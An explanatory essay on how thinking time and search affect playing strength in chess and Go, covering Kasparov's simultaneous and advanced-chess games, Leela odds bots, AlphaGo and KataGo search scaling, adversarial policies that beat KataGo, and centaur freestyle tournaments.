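In a simultaneous exhibition, a strong player faces several weaker ones at once and has to divide time among the boards, while each opponent has only one game to think about. Kasparov played a series of such matches against national teams, with four to eight opponents at a time. If a full round of moves took three minutes, he would have had between 22 and 45 seconds for each move.

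Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, used these matches to test whether experts rely mainly on recognising familiar patterns or on calculating ahead. A player who relied mainly on calculation should have played much worse with so little time. They concluded that Kasparov played only slightly below his tournament level, and that recognition therefore matters much more than calculation.

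Chabris and Hearst objected that Gobet and Simon had not reported how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet reported this in his reply and added four more matches. Kasparov's median performance was 2682, and the middle half of his results covered a range of about 200 points. His tournament rating was then between about 2700 and 2850, so his performance dropped by somewhere between 20 and 170 points. The results vary too much to estimate the drop more precisely.

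Even so, the loss seems smaller than Regan's figures would predict. Playing four to eight boards halves the time per move two to three times, which at 93 points per halving would lower Kasparov's performance rating by 190 to 280 points. Several things may explain the difference. Kasparov knew many opening moves by heart and could play them in seconds. He could also take time from the easy boards and spend it on the critical ones, much as the online players did from one move to the next. His performance rating also reflects results against weaker opponents, who may not have punished some of his errors.

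The matches are better evidence about the value of expertise than about how it works. A lead of 240 rating points, such as 2750 against 2510, can roughly make up for having a sixth of the time, and Kasparov did better than that. Adriaan de Groot, who pioneered the psychology of chess in the 1940s, said that the former world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, a comparison Gobet repeats. The amateur had 180 times as long, but de Groot was comparing their understanding of the position, not the results of games.

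Recognition and calculation are also hard to separate, because familiar patterns suggest which moves to examine at each step of the calculation. In *Adaptive expert decision making*, Campitelli and Gobet (2004) later found that earlier research had greatly underestimated how much experts can calculate, and that experts switch between the two methods as the task requires. A player who can switch loses less playing strength in fast games than one who has to calculate everything.

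### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against the World Team, a group of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who chose their moves by vote. Microsoft hosted the game, which was open to anyone. It lasted four months, and Kasparov won in 62 moves.

Each side had 24 hours per move in Kasparov's game against the World Team, so it was not a time-odds contest. But Kasparov had far fewer people working on his side. The World Team could examine many lines of play in parallel and check them with chess programs, and its members could discuss the position while Kasparov was deciding on his move. He could read much of their analysis because they posted it on a public forum.

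Kasparov said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game. Most of the voters were amateurs who would have lost quickly to him on their own, so the combination of many players and long thinking time clearly helped. One game isn't enough to tell how many rating points the voters gained from this combination, or how much of the gain came from the number of players and how much from the time.

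The votes alone probably contributed little, because if thousands of amateurs share a misunderstanding, a vote will reproduce it. Microsoft had appointed four young players to recommend moves, and one of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked with volunteers to organise the analysis. From move 10 to move 50, the voters chose her recommendation every time. On move 58 her recommendation did not reach them in time, and they chose a worse move. Repeated attempts at programming problems also need someone to recognise the good ones.

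## Humans with extra pieces and extra time against Leela

For about twenty years, chess engines have been strong enough to beat people at any speed, so a match on equal terms can't show how much thinking time helps the human. Giving the human extra pieces makes the result uncertain again. Since late 2023, a group of volunteers has run versions of the engine Leela that start without a knight, a rook or a queen and play anyone who challenges them on Lichess. These bots passed a million games in December 2025, according to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

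These games isolate the effect of human thinking time better than tournament records do. Leela usually moves within a second or two, however long its opponent has, so extra time mostly affects the human's play.

### Playing without a piece

Leela is an open-source chess engine that uses the same method as AlphaZero, the program that learned chess in 2017 by playing millions of games against itself. A neural network rates moves and positions, and a search explores the most promising lines further.

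A normal engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a rook down, every move loses against best play, and the engine doesn't favor the moves that a human would find hardest to answer. Brunetti (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, discussed a lost position with Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes and runs the odds bots. Black can either give up a rook for nothing or make a king move that allows a brilliant forced checkmate. Engines give up the rook, and Brunetti defended that choice because it avoids immediate mate. Kaufman replied that any opponent would take the rook, while even a grandmaster might miss the mate. He preferred the king move's 1% chance of saving the game to the 0.001% chance after giving up the rook.

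The first odds bots used a setting called contempt, which makes Leela judge positions as if its opponent were weaker. This worked well when Leela started without a knight, but according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, it played much worse with more pieces missing. When the bishops were missing, the network seemed to treat them as still on the board. The volunteers therefore trained new networks on games in which Leela started a piece down against a network that imitates human play. Training each one took 100,000 to 500,000 games.

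According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the best earlier record at knight odds against grandmasters was the engine Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. A retrained Leela then did much better, beating grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses at 15+10. The opponents were different and the Lenderman match was unofficial, so the two records don't show exactly how much the training added.

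Setting traps is only part of the method. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that the side with less material should avoid equal exchanges against any opponent, since having 8 units against 9 is better than 4 against 5. Grandmaster Sadler writes that in odds chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that Leela often gives up a couple of extra pawns to do it.

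### The Jerusalem match

On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela at 90+30, a normal tournament pace. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 38 games, 31 of them at rook odds. The organisers paid prizes for wins and draws so that people would try hard, and they could rule out cheating because everyone was in one room. The players used real boards and entered their moves online when they were ready. Leela had White, without its queenside rook, and played up to 12 games at once at blitz speed on a single home computer.

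The 17 players who took rook odds had official ratings from 1900 to 2463, with an average of 2166 over the 31 games. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. This gave it a performance rating of 2321, which means a player rated 2321 would expect the same score against these opponents in normal chess. Its performance rating was higher in the 17 games against titled players, at 2417, with 9 wins, 5 draws and 3 losses.

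Leela won with complicated tactics that masters can usually see given enough time. It kept the positions so messy that its opponents eventually overlooked something or ran short of time. The five human winners simplified into endgames they could win.

Kaufman also looked at Lichess's accuracy score, a percentage based on how much each move worsens the player's position according to Stockfish. Nobody won with less than 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. A player who keeps a winning position throughout is bound to score well, so the winners' scores are not very surprising. But the losers' scores show that fairly accurate play was sometimes not enough, even with an extra rook and two hours on the clock.

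The other seven games were too few to tell us much. Leela won both games at knight odds, including one against the top-rated player. At two-knight odds it won one, drew three and lost one, and a computer crash caused one of the draws.

### How much a doubling of human time is worth

For comparison, Kaufman collected the bot's rook-odds games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, most of them at 3+2:

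| | Blitz, mostly 3+2 | Classical, 90+30 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' average rating | 2714 | 2166 |
| Leela's wins, draws and losses | 39, 11, 9 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Leela's score | 75% | 71% |
| Leela's performance rating | 2909 | 2321 |

Leela scored about as well against leading grandmasters who had a few minutes each as against club masters who had two hours. The performance ratings from the two sets of games differ by 588 points. Kaufman rounds this to 600 and interprets it as the difference in how well humans play at the two speeds.

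In a 60-move game, a player gets 5 minutes at 3+2 and 120 minutes at 90+30, which is 24 times as much, or about 4.6 doublings. People gained 588 Elo points over that range, or roughly 130 points each time their thinking time doubled.

This estimate is uncertain because it relies on 31 games on one side and 59 on the other. The 95% margin of error on the gap is about 140 points, even if we treat every game as independent, so the gain per doubling could be anywhere from about 100 to 160 points. The usual estimate of the gap between blitz and classical in normal chess is around 500 points, so Kaufman suggests that odds play widens it, but 500 is well within the margin of error.

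The figure is also more likely to be too high than too low. Twelve of the 17 rook-odds players in Jerusalem were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. If the field was 100 points stronger than its ratings, the gain falls to about 106 points per doubling. Leela also tends to allow an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly for it. Weaker players accept these draws and stronger ones play on, which lowers Leela's performance against a weaker field. The games against titled players alone give about 107 points. The blitz games were ordinary online games rather than a supervised event with prizes, so some of the grandmasters may not have tried as hard.

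Other estimates are similar. Regan's measurements of move quality, which involve no handicap, work out to about 117 points per doubling over nearly the same range. Kaufman thinks a player would need to be about 100 points stronger for an even match at 45+30 than at 90+30. That cuts the time from 120 minutes to 75, about two thirds of a doubling, so a full doubling would be worth almost 150 points. However, this is a rough judgement based on watching a great many of these games, not a separate measurement.

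All of these figures are well above the gains of top engines, but they don't show that people use time better than machines. Engines are rated on a separate scale that includes no humans, and weaker engines gain more from each doubling than strong ones.

The clock also seems to matter more than some large differences in material. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 to Leela at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. He had expected the bigger handicap to help more. Those scores correspond to deficits of about 340 and 130 rating points, so getting rook odds instead of knight odds was worth roughly 200 points. Kaufman's estimates for classical chess imply the same difference: a player rated about 2600 would be an even match for Leela at knight odds, and one rated about 2400 at rook odds. Moving from 3+2 to 90+30 was worth about three times as much. However,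 Nakamura's matches were short, and Kaufman's computer got a faster graphics card between them.

### The fair time control

Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* had already noticed the effect of the clock in early 2024, when the knight-odds bot had played about 1,800 games. Its estimated level against strong players was:

| Time control | Games | Lichess rating | Official rating |
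|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid, 5+5 or longer | about 200 | 2800 | 2630 |
| Blitz, 3+2 to 5+3 | about 140 | 3000 | 2700 |
| Bullet, 1+1 | about 180 | over 3400 | above any human |

Leela won 178 of the bullet games, drew 2 and lost none. The difference between rapid and blitz is 200 points on the Lichess scale but 70 on the official one, so any conversion between the two scales is rough.

A player who starts a knight up is already winning and mainly has to avoid mistakes, so shorter time controls help Leela. The developers concluded that anyone strong enough to beat Leela at long time controls must have a "fair time control", at which the chances are even. One Israeli grandmaster scored 4.5–4.5 at 15+5 in 2024, a result Blass found when he checked a claim by Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. The rules for Liang's match that December allowed a search for his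 fair time control, since the match was to start at 10+5 and he could ask for a different time limit after every two games.

Two results from January 2025 show that extra thinking time can outweigh a difference in skill. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin won an eight-game classical match against Leela at knight odds, with two wins, five draws and one loss. A day later Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5–0.5 at the same odds, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. Kaufman reported both results in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

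The Jerusalem figures allow a rough calculation of the fair time control at rook odds. A player rated R should be level with Leela when the clock for 60 moves is about

120 minutes × 2^(−(R − 2321)/128)

For a leading grandmaster rated 2714, this gives about 14 minutes, or close to 10+5. For a grandmaster rated 2550, it gives about 35 minutes, which fits Kaufman's remark that the bots now beat grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games at rook odds. The average Jerusalem player, rated 2166, would need more than four and a half hours. The last figure is doubtful because people gain less from each doubling of their time as games get longer. If the gains shrink fast enough, there may be no fair time control for such a player.

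### One extra second per move

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that gives up its queen for the opponent's knight. The time limit was 3+0, 2+1 or 1+2, each giving 3 minutes for 60 moves. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that after 300 games Leela had scored over 86% against the strongest entrants, so Kaufman raised the limit to 3+1.

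Leela's performance was more than 100 points lower with the extra second per move. Over 60 moves, that second increases a player's time from 3 minutes to 4, or about 0.4 of a doubling. At 130 points per doubling, this should be worth only about 55 points. Practice probably explains part of the difference, since most of the slower games came after people had got used to the bot. Beating Leela also took more than 70 moves on average, and an increment guarantees some time for every move in a long endgame, when a player at 3+0 may have only a few seconds left.

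Even at 3+1, almost everyone lost. Jeffery Xiong, who has an official blitz rating above 2700, won the prize with a score of 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. The next best score was 25–32, by the international master Felix Xie. Several other grandmasters also fell well short of the prize.

Kaufman then set up a challenge at two-knight odds and returned the time limit to 3+0, this time without allowing 2+1. International master Kacper Drozdowski had just beaten the two-knight-odds bot convincingly in test games at 3+1.

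Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that such fast games prove nothing because simple blunders are too easy to make, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. This is a reasonable criticism of blitz as a test of chess understanding, but those blunders are also how a short clock weakens a human player. Kaufman replied that longer games make cheating harder to detect and that titled players rarely agree to them for small prizes. He added that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as a typical 2200 player at 30+10. The 2200 player has ten times as much time, or 3.3 doublings. At 130 rating points per doubling, that would put the grandmaster at about 2630, which is about right.

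### When Leela gets more time

Extra time helps only a player who can use it, and for a while the odds bots couldn't. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested a queen-odds bot against a fixed opponent while changing how many positions it searched before each move. With the ordinary search, it won more games up to a point and then fewer. With Joshi's new method, it kept improving:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
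|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The longer an ordinary search runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. A short search may rate a trap highly because most people would fall into it, but a longer search finds the right reply and drops the trap. Extra time therefore made the bot worse at beating humans, even as it got better at predicting a perfect opponent. The volunteers had to cap the search at about 800 positions per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

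Search-contempt explores the opponent's replies normally for a fixed number of visits, then freezes the share of visits each reply gets. If the right reply has received 30% of the visits and a mistake 70%, the search keeps that mix however long it runs, while it continues to improve Leela's own moves. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 points against people online. The frozen mix can make the opponent look too weak, and the volunteers later added back some ordinary search to prevent blunders.

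Before this change, there was already a hint in Benjamin's match that the cap weakened Leela somewhat at knight odds. Benjamin won two of the first three games. Kaufman then raised the limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000, so that Leela took about 1.5 seconds per move instead of one. Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew the rest, though Kaufman said this could be a coincidence.

A very short clock can weaken the machine's play too. In 2018 Andrew Tang, a grandmaster known for very fast chess, played 44 games against Leela without a handicap and scored 4 points. He scored all of them in games of a minute or less per side, though he played only six longer games, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero*. His only win came in a game with 15 seconds per side. Leela lost its queen to a simple tactic after thinking for less than a tenth of a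 second, and Lichess estimated that it would have avoided the mistake with a quarter of a second.

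## Go programs against professionals and amateurs

Leela's method comes from programs that play Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Programs that relied mainly on search had reached only a strong amateur level. Go programs began to beat professionals in 2015, when developers combined search with trained neural networks. The network can also play without search, so testers can measure how much of a program's strength comes from search during the game and how much from training beforehand.

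### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, used two main networks, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe. The policy network makes a first guess by giving each legal move a probability, which it learned from about 30 million positions in human games. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The search then runs through many possible continuations. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

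Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the policy network's probability, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c sets how much to explore. Early on, the network's guess mostly decides which moves the search tries. As N grows, the results matter more. AlphaGo finally plays the move it has tried most often. Go programmers measure the amount of search in "visits", and each visit is one run through the possible continuations.

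AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, had a single network and learned only from games against itself. Its search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, and training then adjusted the network to guess those moves without searching. The next search started from a better guess. In effect, training stored the results of past searches so the program didn't have to repeat them during a game.

### Time limits in matches against professionals

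AlphaGo's ten games against Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 look like a small test of time controls. Fan Hui played one formal and one informal game a day. In the formal games, each side had an hour and then three 30-second periods, or in practice about 30 seconds per move. The informal games had only the 30-second periods. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2, so Fan Hui did better with less time, the opposite of what human players did against Leela.

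Ten games are too few to support that conclusion. If the clock made no difference and Fan Hui's two wins fell at random among the ten games, both would fall in the informal games 22% of the time. The 5–0 score is also weak evidence, since a program with a 55% chance of winning each game would win five in a row one time in twenty. AlphaGo had less time in the informal games too. Fan Hui also knew that only the formal games counted towards the match, which may have changed how he played.

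Just over a year later, a stronger version of AlphaGo played fast online games against top professionals under the name Master. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it won all 60 games. A player with less than a 95% chance of winning each game would be unlikely to win 60 in a row, so Master was clearly much better than the professionals at that speed.

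The contribution of the fast pace is harder to determine. Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, had won one game out of five against AlphaGo in March 2016, with two hours per player. But DeepMind's tests put that version 1,119 Elo points below Master, so the improvement in the program could easily explain the difference. In May 2017, the Chinese champion Ke Jie played AlphaGo at the slower pace of a formal match and lost all three games.

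In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points of territory, in a match against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Shin had five hours plus 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report.

Shin lost the first game badly, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The second game lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo could have used at most 50 minutes of that, so Shin had at least four hours to think. According to the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, cited in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap. The extra time may have helped Shin do better than they did, but his skill and preparation may have helped too. He chose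 a long standard opening that used up much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

### What search adds to the network

AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move it rated highest, without any search. With five seconds of search per move, the rating rose to 5,185. A gap of 2,130 points means the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it, although ratings that far apart depend on results against opponents in between.

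For KataGo, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated the strength of one network with different amounts of search:

| Visits per move | Gain over no search | Approximate human level |
|---|---|---|
| No search | – | weak professional |
| 8 | 325 points | top 500 in the world |
| 512 | 1,762 points | over 600 points above the best human |

The first three doublings, up to 8 visits, added about 108 points each, and the next six added about 240 each. Chess engines get diminishing returns from more search at the speeds where people test them, but KataGo's returns had not yet started to diminish. Wang and colleagues' extrapolation for an older KataGo network, from 1,600 visits to 80,000, implies about 150 points per doubling. All these figures come from games between versions of the same program, which probably inflates them, as it does in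 chess.

A Go program on a fast machine benefits from search almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero needed about 0.4 seconds for 1,600 visits, so a program can still search a lot within a time limit that feels very short to a human.

Because search consults the network again and again, a better but slower network can make the whole program worse. DeepMind tested this by replacing AlphaGo's policy network with larger ones. Some versions also looked at two, four or eight rotated and mirrored copies of each position and averaged the answers. Silver and colleagues reported how often each beat the standard version:

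| Policy network | Time per evaluation | Wins without search | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| Larger | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| Larger, 2 copies averaged | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| Larger, 4 copies averaged | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| Larger, 8 copies averaged | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

The slowest network tied with the four-copy version for best at choosing a move without search, but it lost almost every game once both sides could search. Between the second row and the last, evaluation time doubles three times and the Elo rating falls by about 550 points, or roughly 180 per doubling. The averaging was also partly redundant, because AlphaGo's search already rotates or mirrors the board at random for each evaluation and averages the results.

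The larger network without averaging was worth the extra time, since it took only 50% longer and still won 55% of the games with search. KataGo's developers faced the same trade-off in May 2024, when they released a larger, slower network. They expected it to be stronger than the faster networks even with equal total time.

Adding machines was a less efficient way to make AlphaGo faster. Going from 8 graphics processors to 176, with a similar increase in ordinary processors, raised its rating by 250 points. That is about 55 points per doubling, less than a third of the gain from a faster network. The comparison is rough because the larger system started from a higher rating and had to coordinate many machines.

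### Training in place of search

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui searched for five seconds per move on 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's network without any search was rated only 89 Elo points lower. Better training and network design had almost made up for the lack of search.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules and works on boards of any size, so Jones could train about 200 networks with little compute, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and played the snapshots against one another.

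Strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation, or 150 per doubling, until the networks came close to perfect play. Jones also varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move. A program with ten times the training needed about a fifteenth of the computation during play to be equally strong. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position.

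As a formula, the computation needed during play for a fixed strength is proportional to

(training computation)^(−1.18)

since 15 is about 10 to the power 1.18. Reducing the computation during play by a factor of 500 would therefore take about 200 times as much training.

Whether this saves money depends on how many moves the program will play. If the original training cost C and each move costs s, ten times the training costs an extra 9C and saves 14/15 of s on every move, so it pays for itself after about 9.6 × C/s moves. For example, if the original training cost as much as a million moves, the extra training breaks even after about 9.6 million. In a timed contest, however, training happens before the clock starts, so a player who has trained more can move quickly without playing worse.

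Jones had expected computation during play to be much "cheaper" than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. A search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it may face. But training helps in every later game, whereas the results of a search are mostly useful in the current game.

The exact rate may not apply to Go. A small network can learn to play perfectly on a 9×9 Hex board, which no Go program can do on a full board. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength also rises predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago, but left open whether the same law holds for Go and chess. It also notes that a smaller network can be better when moves are timed, because it runs faster.

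The computation needed for training also depends on the method. By a rough measure in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program.

### Five professionals against AlphaGo

In May 2017, DeepMind and the Chinese Go authorities held a series of games in Wuzhen, China. In one, AlphaGo played a team of five professionals who had all been world champions: Zhou Ruiyang, Tang Weixing, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Chen Yaoye. The team could discuss each move but lost after 254 moves, according to the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*, which describes the format as actually putting more pressure on the human side.

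As with the World Team's game against Kasparov, one game can't show how much the players gained from working together. If the five did play better than the best of them would have alone, the improvement wasn't enough to beat AlphaGo.

In another game on the same day, Gu Li and Lian Xiao each had AlphaGo as a partner and took turns with it choosing their side's moves. Lian Xiao's pair won. DeepMind (2017) had presented the format as a way for people and AlphaGo to learn together, and Gu Li said afterwards that such games would give players new ideas (American Go Association, 2017). Both sides included a human, so the game didn't test whether a human partner improves AlphaGo's play. Testing that would require a human-AlphaGo pair to play against AlphaGo alone.

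### Losing patterns that survive more search

A program that plays far above human level can still have weaknesses that a much weaker opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

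The adversary is otherwise bad at Go and loses to amateurs. A single rating scale is therefore misleading, because KataGo beats any amateur, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings, and any break-even speeds calculated from them, are based on the assumption that such cycles don't occur.

People can use the pattern too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned it from the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and won even after giving it nine free stones. A professional with that head start would beat almost anyone. Shin played ordinary Go in 2026, and most observers expected him to lose even though he received two stones.

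More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the improvement was slow:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo was already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, it would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer. From the first row to the last, its visits double about 11 times and its result improves by about 460 Elo points, or roughly 40 per doubling, compared with 100 to 240 in ordinary games. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, and KataGo ran many searches in parallel in those games, which makes each visit somewhat less useful.

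The improvement is probably slow because the search uses the same network to pick moves and to judge the resulting positions. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, extra visits mostly repeat the mistake until the search reaches the capture. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions where KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits.

Training helped KataGo against attacks it had already seen. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring pattern. A later KataGo network, using only 32 visits per move, then won all 50 games against the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 7 out of 40 at 100,000.

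Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design that might not share the weakness. Against each defence, they trained a new attacker and gave the defending program 65,536 visits per move:

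| Defence | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used variants of the ring pattern. People can easily see what these variants have in common, but the networks apparently learned to handle particular examples rather than the general idea. The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. The attacker in the second row needed 26% as much computation as the program it attacked, and it still lost more games than it won.

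Extra search did work well against some other attacks. One attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another, which didn't use a ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and also became less effective as KataGo searched more. More thinking time can repair some systematic errors but not others, and you can't tell which from the program's strength in ordinary games.

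More training is not a reliable remedy either. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied simplified poker and several other games under a different kind of attack, in which an opponent removes some of a program's available moves. The programs did not recover when they trained longer under attack.

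## Human players using engines in advanced, freestyle and correspondence chess

KataGo kept making the same mistake against the ring of stones because its search relied on the same network that misjudged the ring. A human partner could have told it which moves to examine. Chess players have done this with engines since 1998, in games where both sides may use computers. They call a human and an engine playing together a centaur if the human makes the final choice. The games have ranged from an hour per player to several days per move, so we can compare what the human added at different speeds and how much time the human's contribution took.

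### Kasparov and Topalov in León

Kasparov devised the first format, which he called advanced chess. In June 1998 he played six games in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a computer with a chess program and 60 minutes per game. They could consult a database of past games only in the third and fourth rounds, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. The match ended 3–3. Hartston (1998), in *Chess*, reported two wins each and two draws, followed by a five-minute play-off that Kasparov won.

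A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, in rapid games with 25 minutes per player. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. This is plausible, since with computers both players could check their moves for blunders, but the change was probably smaller than the two scores suggest. If Kasparov was 100 rating points stronger in both matches, his expected score from six games was about 3.8, so scoring 3 would be quite ordinary and winning 4–0 would be lucky.

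Neither Kasparov nor Topalov faced an engine on its own, so their match doesn't show what the humans added to the engines. They probably added a lot, because home computers still played 300 to 400 points below Kasparov at the time. But Kasparov wrote that he and Topalov had little time to consult their computers and that their games were far from perfect. According to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*, grandmasters at the annual León tournament played with computers for five years. The organisers then dropped the format.

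### The amateurs who won in 2005

In freestyle chess, a team can include any number of people, computers and programs, and an engine can also play alone. From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* held eight online freestyle tournaments, known as PAL/CSS. Time controls ranged from 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move to 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move.

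Engines did badly in the first Freestyle tournament. The chess supercomputer Hydra entered on two machines, with 16 and 32 processors, and neither reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). One engine without human help did reach them, but a grandmaster using a less powerful computer outclassed it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

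The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, playing as ZackS. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400. They used three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a team led by the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov by 2.5–1.5, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They first chose candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each then explored different moves. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had also studied how each engine evaluated different kinds of position, so they knew when to distrust it.

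Stephen and Cramton did much of their work before their games began. For the game that decided the final, Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games. On move 16 they played a move from a correspondence game that Stephen had found several months earlier. By then the increments had given them two minutes more than they started with, while Dobrov had about 54 minutes left. They later used this lead to test different plans, and by move 25 Dobrov had caught up on time. On move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine preferred because another move made Dobrov's only sensible plan harder to carry out.

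They had more trouble when an opponent surprised them. In one earlier game they spent a long time considering a possible knight sacrifice, couldn't reach a clear conclusion and soon had a position that was probably lost. They blamed the rather short time control for failures like this in very complex positions.

Kasparov famously concluded from the tournament that weak humans with machines and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong humans with machines and a worse process. The evidence for this was thin at the time. The title depended on a single win from a prepared opening, since the other three games of the final were draws. The claim is also somewhat circular, because the main reason to think ZackS had the better process is that they won. And "weak human" is a misleading description of two people who knew their engines so well.

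Later events further support the claim. Nickel's *Freestyle Chess* reports that ZackS were still chasing the leader in the second-to-last round of the fifth final in 2007. ChessBase reported that Cramton qualified for the eighth final under another name. But strong players did well too. The team of Vasik Rajlich, an international master who wrote the engine Rybka, won the third and sixth events.

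Engines alone had one striking success in the sixth event, when a 32-processor machine called Mission Control came first among 112 participants in the qualifying tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came only sixth in the ten-player final (Arno Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Preparation may help explain the difference. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in these events, noted that centaurs had a larger advantage in round-robin finals than in open tournaments, where players learn their pairings at short notice.

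### How good were the moves?

Tournament results depend on the few games that aren't drawn, so Regan graded the moves instead. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events with 849 by engines alone from the same years, where a performance is one entrant's moves in one event. If people had added nothing, the centaurs (humans playing with engines) should have taken about half of the top places.

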